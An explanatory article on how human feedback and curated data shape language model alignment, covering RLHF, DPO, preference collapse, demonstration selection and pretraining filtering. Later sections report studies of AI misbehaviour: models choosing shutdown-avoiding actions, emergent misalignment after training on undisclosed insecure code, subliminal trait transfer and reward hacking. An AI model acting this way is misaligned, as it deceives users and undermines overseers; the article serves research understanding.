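# Human feedback and curated data in AI alignment

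## How human judgments become training signals

In language model training, human feedback means the example answers that people write and the judgments they make about a model's answers, which developers collect to make the model behave as they want. A model first goes through pretraining, in which it adjusts its parameters to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a huge body of text. Nothing in that task rewards an answer for being helpful, true or harmless. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) shows the result with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model, continues with George W. Bush and then goes on to governors, executive orders and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which has gone through feedback training, gives Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stops.

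Post-training is everything developers do to a model after pretraining. Lambert divides it into three parts: imitation of example answers, tuning on human preferences, and reinforcement learning on problems such as mathematics where a program can check the answer. Human judgment matters most in the second part, because no program can check whether advice is kind or a summary is good. The main method for this part is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Researchers used an early version in 2017 to train agents on Atari games and applied it to language models in 2019. It became famous with ChatGPT.

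The standard recipe comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), OpenAI's paper on the InstructGPT model. Developers have since added a good deal to the recipe, but most of the vocabulary dates from that paper.

### One prompt through the recipe

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the prompt "Please suggest a drink" as a toy case.

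First, an annotator (a person who writes, rates or compares examples) writes a good reply to a prompt. The prompt and reply together are called a demonstration. The developers then train the model to imitate the reply, using the same next-token objective as in pretraining but counting only the reply's tokens. This is called supervised fine-tuning. Ouyang and colleagues used a screening test to select about 40 contractors for the work, and used about 13,000 prompts at this stage.

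Imitation is limited because a demonstration raises the probability of one answer without showing which other answers are worse. People also often find it easier to compare two answers than to write an excellent one. So the next step is to draw two responses from the tuned model, say "I would suggest coffee" (A) and "I would suggest tea" (B), and ask an annotator which is better. This produces a preference pair, which is two responses to the same prompt, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. Ouyang and colleagues instead had annotators rank between four and nine responses at once, on 33,000 prompts. A ranking of four contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so annotators can produce many comparisons with little effort.

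Reinforcement learning needs a score for every response that the model produces during training, far more than people could read. The developers therefore train a second model, the reward model, to predict the annotators' choices. It is usually a copy of the fine-tuned model with the last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number, r. The link between that number and the human choice is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the 1950s for paired comparisons:

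P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any number into a probability. If the two scores are equal, A wins half the time. If A scores 1 point higher, it wins about 73% of the time, and if it scores 3 points higher, about 95%. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change it.

To fit the reward model, the developers minimize −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), averaged over all pairs. Suppose 100 annotators compare the two drinks and 70 choose coffee. A gap of zero costs 0.693 per label on average. A gap of 2 does worse, at 0.727, because it makes the 30 votes for tea look very improbable and the loss penalizes that heavily. The minimum, 0.611, lies at a gap of ln(7/3) ≈ 0.85, which is the logarithm of the odds of 70 to 30. So a well-fitted reward model records how large the majority was as well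 as which side won. (Real datasets rarely have a hundred votes on one pair, and the model has to estimate such splits from many similar pairs.)

The formula assumes that both drinks sit on one common scale and that the 30 votes for tea are random scatter around it. Some of those annotators may have clicked carelessly and others may just like tea, but the fitted gap is 0.85 either way.

Now the policy update. "Policy" is the term for the language model in training, seen as a probability distribution π(y|x) over responses y to a prompt x. This stage needs prompts but no new human labels; InstructGPT used 31,000. The policy produces a response, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the parameters so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Ouyang and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how far each update can move the policy.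 The quantity to maximize is

E[r(x, y)] − β · D_KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average reward. The second is a penalty for drifting away from a frozen reference model π_ref, normally the model after imitation. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence D_KL is the average of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows as the policy gives more probability to responses that the reference model would rarely produce. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is needed because the reward model is accurate only on responses similar to those it was fitted on, and because without it the policy tends to produce only a few high-scoring answers.

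This objective has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The optimal policy π* multiplies the probability that the reference model gave to a response by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, then rescales the results so that they sum to 1. This is optimal because the objective for a given prompt x equals β log Z(x) − β · D_KL(π ‖ π*), which is largest when π and π* are the same. The rescaling constant Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. Nobody can compute it for a real language model, so developers have to approach the solution through repeated trials and updates.

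Annotators preferred the responses of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model, trained with human feedback, to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues cautioned that the training procedure aligned the model with the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their annotators and researchers.

### Skipping the reward model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, noticed that the exact solution also works backwards. Solve it for the reward and you get

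r(x, y) = β log [π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

The awkward constant Z(x) depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the constant cancels. What remains is a loss that developers can apply to the policy directly, known as direct preference optimization (DPO):

L_DPO = −log σ( β log [π(y_c|x) / π_ref(y_c|x)] − β log [π(y_r|x) / π_ref(y_r|x)] )

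Here y_c is the chosen response and y_r the rejected one. This is the reward model's loss, except that the separate score is replaced by how much the policy has raised or lowered a response's probability relative to the reference model, measured as a log ratio. There is no second model to train and no sampling during training.

Each update raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, weighted by how badly the policy currently orders the pair. At the start, policy and reference are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the weight is one half. Once the policy separates a pair clearly in the right direction, the weight falls towards zero and the pair has little further effect. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without the weight could cause the model to degenerate.

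A drawback of DPO is its heavy dependence on the reference model. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) points out that the implied reward is undefined for a response to which the reference model gives zero probability, and poorly calibrated where that probability is small. People often reuse public preference pairs whose responses came from another model, so the reference model may give those responses little probability. On-policy data, meaning responses sampled from the model being trained, avoids the problem. For cases where the model that produced the responses is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues proposed a partial remedy, which is to train the reference model to imitate the chosen responses before running DPO.

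### How 70% becomes 99.98%

In the drinks example, the reward gap is 0.85 in favour of coffee. If the reference model suggests coffee and tea equally often and we ignore all other responses, the exact solution gives odds of (7/3)^(1/β) for coffee. At β = 1, the policy suggests coffee 70% of the time, the same as the share of annotators who preferred it. At β = 0.5, the odds are squared and coffee's share rises to about 84%. At β = 0.1, the odds are raised to the tenth power, roughly 4,800 to 1, so the policy almost never suggests tea.

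The same arithmetic for other majorities:

| β | 51% prefer A | 70% prefer A | 80% prefer A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 70% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 52% | 84% | 94% |
| 0.1 | 60% | 99.98% | 99.9999% |
| 0.01 | 98% | ≈100% | ≈100% |

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that practitioners typically set β low, between 0.01 and 0.1, for both RLHF and DPO. DPO doesn't avoid the distortion, since exactly the same policy minimizes its loss on seventy labels for coffee and thirty for tea. With no penalty at all (β = 0), the policy always chooses the majority's answer, even if the majority is only 51%. Xiao and colleagues call this extreme outcome preference collapse. They stress that bad data isn't the cause, because the distortion persists even if the reward model represents human preferences perfectly.

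Both groups blame the KL penalty, even though removing it makes things worse. They object that a single coefficient, β, controls both how evenly the policy spreads its answers and how closely it sticks to the reference model. Suppose the reference model had suggested coffee only 10% of the time. At β = 1, the trained policy would suggest it about 21% of the time, far below the 70% of people who wanted it. At β = 0.1, it would suggest coffee 99.8% of the time. Some β in between would give 70%, but it would be different for every prompt.

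Slocum and colleagues therefore split the penalty into two terms with separate coefficients, one for the spread and one for closeness to the reference model. Xiao and colleagues replace the penalty with a term that rewards spread. When they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, their measure of the distance between the policy and the reward model's preferences was 2.23 with standard RLHF and 1.57 with their version. For the smaller OPT-1.3B, the distances were 1.16 and 0.68. The mismatch therefore occurs in trained models as well as in theory, and their version removes only part of it.

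It is less clear how close an ordinary training run comes to the exact solution. Developers can stop training before the policy gets there. Xiao and colleagues think OpenAI has done this, but they add that stopping on the way to a skewed target still leaves some skew. Symptoms of the skew still appear in practice. When Slocum and colleagues asked a DPO-trained model for a hundred short stories about a doctor and a close relative, it repeatedly used the same name for the doctor and the same family relationship.

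Whether this is a fault depends on why the annotators disagreed. Rafailov and colleagues point out that if half of all people believe a misconception, nobody wants a model to assert it in half of its answers. If the 30 votes for tea were mistakes, then sharpening the majority corrects the labels, as a majority vote would. Slocum and colleagues concede this, and found that their method did best at a setting well short of proportional representation. Their motivating example asks how best to reduce income inequality, where 55% favour a higher minimum wage and the rest split over three other policies. In that case, a model that gives the majority answer 99% of the time misreports what people think. The reward model's scores look the same whether annotators made mistakes or held different views, so the training objective treats the two cases alike.

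### The pipeline behind the labels

So far the preference pairs have simply been there. Song (2026), in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, a survey of how developers build such data, writes the whole process as one formula:

D = { (x, y, s) : x ~ P(x), y ~ S(y|x), s ~ E(s|x, y) }

The dataset D consists of prompts x drawn from a distribution of tasks P, sets of candidate responses y produced by some strategy S, and preference signals s assigned by an evaluator E. A final step converts the signals into a form that a training objective can use. Song calls producing the responses "response synthesis", assigning the signals "preference evaluation", and converting them "preference instantiation".

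Response synthesis limits what later steps can learn. If the candidates for the drinks prompt are coffee and tea, no amount of annotation will produce evidence about water. Candidates can come from a fixed collection, often the output of a stronger model, or from the current policy. Using a fixed collection takes less computation but trains the policy on responses it would rarely give. Sampling from the current policy can be unstable when its responses are poor.

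At the evaluation stage, a person or a model judges the candidates. The original recipe used only people. Many developers now use AI feedback, which consists of ratings, comparisons or critiques from a model, often an LLM judge (a language model prompted to score or compare responses). Either kind of evaluator can be unreliable. An evaluator may judge a whole response or a smaller part, down to a single step of reasoning, and may give one overall verdict or separate ones for qualities such as helpfulness and safety.

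Instantiation, the step that turns judgments into training examples, can affect how well a reward model learns. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues first split their rankings into pairs and shuffled all the pairs together. Because pairs from the same ranking overlap heavily, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data. Keeping all the pairs from one prompt in a single training step stopped the overfitting and improved accuracy on held-out comparisons, even though the labels were the same. The same judgments can also become separate scores, pairs or full rankings, each of which suits different training objectives.

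Song insists that this data is dynamic, meaning that it changes with the policy. Later recipes support this. According to Lambert, Tülu 3, a fully documented open recipe from 2024, used about a million mostly synthetic demonstrations, then about a million on-policy preference pairs, and then some 10,000 prompts with checkable answers. The leading models of 2026 go through many rounds of training, but their developers have not published the full details, so outsiders cannot tell how much human judgment still goes into them or at which stage.

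### Data-centric and algorithm-centric alignment

A developer who dislikes how a model turned out can change the feedback or change how training uses it. *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (Yeh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls the first approach data-centric alignment and the second algorithm-centric alignment. Data-centric alignment aims for feedback data that accurately reflect human values, preferences and goals. The feedback should be accurate and reliable (quality) and cover the full range of human values and preferences (representativeness). Algorithm-centric alignment works on reward models and optimization algorithms, seeking theoretical guarantees or reward structures that lead to the wanted behaviour. The term "data-centric" comes from data-centric AI, an older movement in machine learning that *Data-centric Artificial Intelligence* (Zha, Bhat and colleagues,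 2023) describes as a shift from improving models on fixed datasets to systematically engineering the data. Andrew Ng and colleagues launched a data-centric AI competition in which entrants could change only the dataset.

Yeh and colleagues argue that algorithm-centric work tends to assume that its data already reflect what people want. They present the data-centric approach as a complement to that work, and which of the two does more for alignment is in dispute. The typical difficulties they list for the data-centric approach are bias, unreliable feedback, the cost of collecting at scale, and diversity. Those for the algorithm-centric approach include reward hacking (the policy finds responses that score well without being good), robustness under uncertainty, and the aggregation of diverse preferences. Disagreement among people appears on both lists. For example, the tea drinkers may never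 be asked, and even if they are, their 30% may be lost in training at β = 0.1.

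## Training on selected demonstrations and documents

A developer can curate data before anyone compares two responses, either by choosing the demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning or by changing the pretraining text. Starting with demonstrations takes fewer resources, because a surprisingly small number of them can turn a pretrained model into a passable assistant.

To see why this might work, think of the pretrained model as a mixture of many kinds of document:

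π(y|x) = Σ_k P(k|x) · P(y|x, k)

Here k is a kind of document, such as a recipe, a forum thread or a page of search results. After "How to cook an omelette?", the model might continue with a recipe or with ten more cooking questions. The demonstrations are all of one kind, the helpful answer, and training on them raises that kind's weight P(k|x). Since the same parameters handle every prompt, the change carries over to prompts that the demonstrations don't cover.

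Picking one kind of document out of a thousand takes only about 10 bits of information (log₂ 1000). Learning what goes into a good omelette, which is part of P(y|x, k), takes far more, but the model already did that in pretraining. This is a simplification, since no real network keeps a neat list of document kinds. But it fits the research reviewed in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), where fine-tuning mostly changed the probabilities of stylistic tokens.

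### A thousand examples

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 demonstrations. They took 750 from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, wrote 200 themselves, and drew the last 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. The prompts varied, but the answers kept to one style. Their "superficial alignment hypothesis" is that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which format to use when responding to users.

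Crowd workers compared the resulting model, LIMA, with other systems on 300 prompts. They preferred LIMA's response or saw no clear difference in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. Including ties makes LIMA look slightly better, since the workers preferred GPT-4's response in the other 57% of its comparisons. LIMA also did better than the same LLaMA model trained on Alpaca, a set of 52,000 demonstrations generated by DaVinci003. When Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-4 the crowd workers' instructions, its judgments were largely similar. Zhou and colleagues wrote 230 of the 300 test prompts themselves, and they acknowledge that the writers of the test prompts had been in close contact with the writers of the training prompts.

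"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" tested the effects of data quality and quantity separately by training smaller 7B models and having ChatGPT grade their answers from 1 to 6. Filtering the Stack Exchange examples for quality and style raised the average grade by about half a point, while training on up to 16 times as many filtered examples made no difference. Small additions could help a lot if they supplied a missing format. LIMA's original training data contained no conversations with more than one turn, and adding 30 raised the share of excellent turns in test conversations from 45% to 76%. The model was weaker on safety. Trained on only 13 demonstrations of refusing harmful requests, it responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive prompts, including only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent.

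In *AlpaGasus*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) replaced manual curation with ratings from ChatGPT, which scored the accuracy of every Alpaca demonstration from 0 to 5. They kept the 9,229 of 52,002 demonstrations that scored at least 4.5. GPT-4, the main judge, compared each pair of answers in both orders. On all four test sets, it rated the models trained on the kept demonstrations above those trained on the full set. Three people also compared the 13B models on 160 prompts. By majority vote, the model trained on the filtered data won 63, tied 64 and lost 33.

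Random subsets of the same size did worse, so the gain didn't come from having less data. Training on 9,000 of the kept examples gave better results than training on 3,000 or 6,000, so quantity still helped once quality was high. This is hard to reconcile with LIMA's plateau. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, the 13B model trained on all of Alpaca scored higher than the one trained on the filtered data, 47.9% to 46.1%.

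### Evidence against the hypothesis

The main results for both models come from judges who compared answers by overall impression. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) gave a reason to distrust such judgments. Crowd workers rated weaker models fine-tuned on ChatGPT's outputs as competitive with ChatGPT. But these models had picked up ChatGPT's style without its factual accuracy, and more targeted tests found that they had closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT on tasks that the imitation data barely covered.

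In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 grade-school maths problems. On a maths test, the LIMA copy got 14.7% right and the maths copy 46.5%. GPT-4o, prompted with LIMA's own judging instructions, nevertheless preferred the LIMA copy's answers in 84.4% of cases and the maths copy's in 0.24%. On factual questions that take several steps, however, it preferred the more accurate model.

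Raghavendra and colleagues also sorted the errors by type as the number of examples grew. Formatting errors had largely disappeared after 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but reasoning errors kept falling with more examples. In terms of the mixture above, fine-tuning had improved P(y|x, k) as well as P(k|x), although improving P(y|x, k) took many more examples. Accuracy rose roughly as a power of the number of examples on every task they tested.

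Part of the dispute is about what "knowledge" and "capabilities" mean. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace both words with a length. For a task T, a target score δ and a model with weights θ, they define

C(T_δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that can use θ and scores at least δ on T

The program can contain training data, a few changed parameters or just a prompt, so the definition covers every lightweight way of adapting a model. The hypothesis is then that pretraining makes the shortest program short for many tasks that would otherwise need a very long one. Nobody can compute the shortest length, but the length of any working program is an upper limit. For some tasks, Vergara-Browne and colleagues got strong performance from models of 3 to 32 billion parameters with programs of about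 151 kilobytes, the size of one image file.

This preserves a version of the hypothesis, but it doesn't show that adapting a model is inexpensive, because the count covers only the finished program and leaves out the data and computation spent on finding it. Getting the best performance from a model that has only been pretrained could still take a program of megabytes or gigabytes. Post-training cut that size by several orders of magnitude, so it did much more than change the model's tone. This suggests that a thousand demonstrations are enough to teach format and manner, but that a developer who wants better reasoning has to pay for more.

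### Scoring demonstrations

If a small set is enough for some purposes, developers need a way to pick it without reading 50,000 examples. One early method measures how much the prompt helps the model predict the response, and another selects examples based only on what the prompt requests.

Start with the average loss L(y|x), which is the negative log probability per token that the model assigns to response y after prompt x. Perplexity is its exponential, PPL = e^L, and is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among at each step. The instruction-following difficulty (IFD) score, in the form given by *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026), is

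IFD = PPL(y|x) / PPL(y)

The denominator is the perplexity of the same response without the prompt. Dividing by it removes some of the difficulty of the text itself, such as rare names. A low ratio means that the prompt makes the response much easier to predict, so the model can already connect the two and has little to learn. A ratio close to 1 means that the prompt hardly helps. Above 1, the prompt makes the response harder to predict, which usually means that the two don't match.

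Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) introduced the score in *From Quantity to Quality*, but they divided losses instead of perplexities. Both versions equal 1 when the prompt leaves the loss unchanged, but they can rank examples differently. Suppose the prompt lowers one response's loss from 2.0 to 1.0 and another's from 0.6 to 0.2. The first example counts as harder by the ratio of losses (0.50 against 0.33), but the second counts as harder by the ratio of perplexities (0.67 against 0.37).

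They first grouped the prompts into 100 clusters by similarity and took 10 examples from each. They trained the model briefly on these to give it some practice with instructions, then used it to score the whole dataset. They discarded every example that scored above 1 and trained a fresh model on the highest-scoring examples that remained. With the top 5% of Alpaca, about 2,600 examples, the new model beat the full-data model in a comparison by three people (49 wins, 25 ties and 26 losses). Models trained on random subsets did worse than the full-data model, and those trained on the lowest-scoring examples did worst. *Superfiltering* (2024) later reported that small models rank examples in much the same order as large ones, so the scoring can be done with less compute.

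The formula does not measure whether a response is true. A wrong answer can score well if it is hard for the model to predict. A vague answer that would fit almost any prompt can also score well, as long as its score stays just below 1. As with AlpaGasus, the preferred model also did worse on MMLU, scoring 36.5% against 41.7%.

In *#InsTag*, Lu, Yuan and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT label each query with semantic tags, which are short descriptions of what the user wanted, such as "information request". This gave over 100,000 different tags, many of them near-duplicates. Dropping tags that appeared fewer than 20 times left 8,541. Standardizing spelling and word endings reduced the number to 7,157, and merging tags with similar meanings reduced it to 6,587. They also merged tags that nearly always occurred together, such as "mathematics" and "math problem". They measured a query's complexity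 by its number of tags, and a dataset's diversity by the share of all tags it covers.

To choose 6,000 examples from a pool of 306,044, Lu and colleagues sorted the queries by number of tags, highest first. They went down the list and took each query that had at least one tag they hadn't yet collected on that pass. At the bottom, they cleared the record of collected tags and started again from the top with the remaining queries. The chosen queries averaged 16.6 tags, compared with 4.5 in the pool, and together covered every tag.

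A 13B LLaMA model trained on this selection scored 6.44 on MT-Bench, a set of test conversations that GPT-4 grades out of 10. The best comparable open model, Vicuna, used 125,000 examples and scored 6.39. Matching it with a twentieth of the data is useful, but the lead of 0.05 is about as large as the variation between repeated gradings. When Lu and colleagues varied one property at a time, scores tended to rise with each, although increasing tag coverage from 50% to 90% did little. The method ignores the responses, so it would not help with Alpaca's wrong answers.

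Later tests were less favorable to selection methods in general. *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (2024) used several of them to pick 10,000 examples from large, varied datasets, and none beat random choice consistently by more than one percentage point. The comparison included only five random runs, so it could have missed a modest advantage, but a few methods scored below even the worst random run. *Chasing Random* (2024) found that a strategy's success depended on the dataset, the budget and the benchmark. Perhaps scoring helps most when a dataset contains many bad examples, as Alpaca did, and less when random examples are already decent.

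### Filtering pretraining text

If fine-tuning mostly brings out what a model learned in pretraining, some problems, such as dangerous knowledge, might be easier to fix in pretraining. Developers can train a model to refuse questions that call for this knowledge, but anyone with the weights of an open model can remove the refusals with more fine-tuning.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep knowledge of biological threats out of models altogether. They trained several 6.9B-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, and removed documents related to such threats from the data for some of them. The stricter filter dropped any document containing at least two terms from a blocklist. It removed 8.42% of documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. A less strict version used a small classifier to review the flagged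 documents in the final stage, and removed 4.96% of that stage's documents. Filtering took less than 1% of the training compute.

The researchers measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of harmless biology knowledge that serves as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. They had to fix the test first, because always picking the longest answer gets 46% of the questions right. On the version where the model doesn't see the alternatives side by side, the models trained on filtered data scored at about chance. These models showed no measurable loss of general knowledge.

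The filtered models' resistance also lasted through 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. Earlier safeguards had typically failed within several hundred steps. One of these, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles made it fail quickly, but had no effect on the filtered models. O'Brien and colleagues didn't put their models through normal post-training, so the result applies more to deliberate tampering than to a full commercial pipeline.

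Filtering removes only what a model would have learned in training. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models used it without difficulty. A model with a search tool could do the same. Circuit breaking helped in this case, but no defence withstood fine-tuning combined with a supplied passage. They also tried adding false biology documents in the final stage, with no clear benefit. Fine-tuning on such documents often raised the test scores, possibly because even wrong biology made the models more attuned to the subject.

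### Adding documents about conduct

Pretraining data also includes a great deal of writing about AI, from science fiction to technical papers on deceptive systems. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether this material affects models' behavior in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained four 6.9B-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each and varied only the material about AI. For one model, they removed most of that material, which cut about 9% of the main pretraining data. For two others, they kept it and added synthetic documents, about 1% of the tokens, in which AI systems faced high-stakes decisions and behaved badly (for one model) or well (for the other). The documents imitated news stories, research papers, textbook chapters and film plots.

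Each test question described a situation and offered two actions, one of them misaligned but useful to an AI that wanted, say, to avoid being shut down. The synthetic documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions, with some 2,800 documents of each type per question. That is close to teaching to the test, so Tice and colleagues held back another 1,503 questions and wrote no documents for them. The models chose the misaligned action at these rates before post-training:

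| Pretraining text | Questions with matching documents | Held-back questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI material removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents on badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents on well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The good documents had a large effect and the bad ones had a small effect, and only the effect of the good documents carried over to situations the documents didn't describe.

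All four models then went through the same post-training, with 2.15 million demonstrations and 270,000 preference pairs for DPO. With a system prompt that called for helpful, honest and harmless answers, the model trained on the good documents still chose the misaligned action less often than the unfiltered model, 9% of the time against 34%. Oddly, the model trained on the bad documents also chose it less often than the unfiltered model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training.

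Developers may not need to train a model from scratch to get the benefit. In a comparison of training stages, the misalignment rate after post-training was 15.2% when the good documents were added only in the last 1% of training, and 13.2% when they were present throughout, which took about ten times as many synthetic tokens. The average score on seven capability benchmarks fell by 2 to 4 percentage points.

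Removing text worked for knowledge, where adding false text failed, but adding text worked better than removing it for conduct. A possible reason is that a model can't easily work out a missing biology fact, but when a question poses a dilemma it has to choose something, even if it must guess because its training data included nothing about an AI facing such a choice.

The good documents also gave the AI's reasons for rejecting the other action. Those reasons might be why the effect carried over, but the comparison can't show this because none of the four models was trained on documents without them. (A constitution given to an LLM judge also states principles, but the judge uses them as instructions for labelling, whereas these documents are themselves the training data.) The results also call for caution because the models were small, each configuration ran once, and post-training included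 no reinforcement learning. Choosing between two written options is also very different from acting over many steps with real tools.

### Broad effects of narrow data

Most of these methods rely on a person or model to inspect examples and judge whether they are good to learn from. Two discoveries in 2025 made it less safe to assume that such judgments are reliable.

Betley and colleagues observed emergent misalignment after fine-tuning GPT-4o on examples in which an assistant writes insecure code without telling the user. The model sometimes gave malicious advice or expressed hostility to humans in conversations unrelated to code. As a control, they changed the context so that the user requested the insecure code for a computer security class, and the broad misalignment did not appear. The insecure code alone therefore can't account for the effect, which also seems to depend on what the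 request implies about the person or assistant who would write such code.

This control resembles inoculation prompting, a defence now in use in which developers explicitly request the bad behaviour in the training prompts so that the model doesn't generalize it. Tice and colleagues count it among the best defences. In their tests, pretraining on documents about well-behaved AI didn't prevent emergent misalignment, which limits how much protection to expect from good pretraining data.

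Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for the causes in the training process, the original model and the data. Among models that had learned the narrow task equally well, changing the learning schedule didn't clearly improve behaviour. The original model's internal activations on a test question partly predicted how aligned its answer to that question would be after narrow fine-tuning. Misalignment also varied across questions. The same dataset can therefore affect different models differently, so inspecting the dataset alone misses relevant evidence.

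The second discovery, subliminal learning, is stranger because the examples contain nothing objectionable. As *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarizes the design, Cloud and colleagues prompted a "teacher" model to be obsessed with, for example, cats, had it continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982", and fine-tuned a "student" on the output. Although the data never mentioned cats, the student sometimes came to favour them too. The effect was reliable with GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also appeared in the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B. Cloud and colleagues didn't see it when the teacher and student had different base models. The numbers therefore seem to carry a statistical trace that only a closely related model picks up. A hidden message about cats that any reader could decode should have affected students with other base models too.

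Researchers don't yet know how general this effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute than updating all of a model's weights. LoRA trains small added components, usually less than 1% of the model's parameters, and leaves the original weights unchanged. If the explanation is right, developers who update all the weights have less to worry about. But the paper covers only open-weight models. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't check whether the explanation holds for the GPT models, where the effect was most reliable.

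Reading examples is still worthwhile. It would have caught Alpaca's wrong answers, and a security expert would have spotted the insecure code. But the expert would have had no obvious reason to expect that training on the code would make a model hostile towards humans, and reading the lists of numbers would not have revealed that they could pass on a fondness for cats. Recording which model generated the data would help with hidden traits like this, since the effect seems to need related models. To catch unexpected hostility, developers have to test the trained model on questions very different from anything in its training set.

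## Choosing the prompts and responses to compare

As the drinks example showed, comparisons provide no evidence about responses left out of them. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) proved a version of this point, known as coverage, for DPO in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*. They assume that some process draws two responses to a prompt and that annotators then label the pair according to the Bradley-Terry model. If the process never draws a response, a training step doesn't change that response's probability, however good the response is.

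If a response does appear in the comparisons, whether training raises or lowers its probability depends on its win rate. Suppose coffee wins 70% of its comparisons. Training raises coffee's probability while the policy's log ratios imply a lower win rate, and lowers it if they imply a higher one, such as 80%.

The theorem holds because the DPO loss contains only the probabilities of the two responses in each pair. Every policy with the right odds of coffee to tea therefore gets the same loss, whether it suggests water 1% of the time or 90%.

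### Where DPO ends up

A second theorem describes the policy that minimizes the loss:

π_DPO(y|x) ∝ [π_w(y|x) / π_l(y|x)]^(1/β) · π_ref(y|x)

Here π_w is the distribution of chosen responses, π_l is the distribution of rejected ones, and ∝ means equal after rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1. The theorem assumes that the chosen and rejected responses are independent draws, but it doesn't require the Bradley-Terry model.

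Here is an example with three drinks, where the rejected responses come from the reference model:

| | Coffee | Tea | Water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model (π_ref) | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Chosen responses (π_w) | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Rejected responses (π_l) | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Ratio π_w/π_l | 3 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Policy at β = 1 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Policy at β = 0.5 | 85% | 14% | 1% |
| Policy at β = 0.1 | 99.997% | 0.003% | ≈0% |

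At β = 1 the policy reproduces the chosen responses. Pan and colleagues cite this case when they argue that the quality of the chosen responses limits what DPO can achieve. But developers use lower values, and at β = 0.1 the policy suggests coffee almost every time, even though only 60% of the chosen responses are coffee. If coffee is the best answer, the policy does better than the average response it learned from. If water had never appeared in a pair, its ratio would be 0/0, so the formula would give no value for it.

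The formula's assumption that chosen and rejected responses are independent also matters, because in a real comparison of coffee with tea, choosing one means rejecting the other. With 70 votes for coffee, 30 for tea and a neutral reference model, the best odds of coffee to tea at β = 1 are 7 to 3, as calculated earlier. The formula gives 49 to 9, because independent draws would produce 49 pairs with coffee chosen over tea for every 9 with tea chosen over coffee. The formula is therefore a safer guide to the direction of an effect than to exact probabilities. Pan and colleagues add that DPO and RLHF may converge to very different policies when the Bradley-Terry model doesn't hold. In *Reveal the Mystery of DPO*, Su, Zhu and colleagues (2025) also dispute that DPO has the target its inventors gave.

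### Unseen responses in a neural network

The proof of the coverage theorem adjusts the log ratio of each response separately. A neural network can't do this, because all responses depend on the same parameters. (Even a model with a separate number for each drink would usually shift water's probability slightly, since the probabilities have to sum to 1.)

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) showed that DPO can make the preferred response much less likely. They trained models on a single prompt with one-word answers. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. The loss can still improve in such a case, as long as the probability of "Never" falls by a larger factor.

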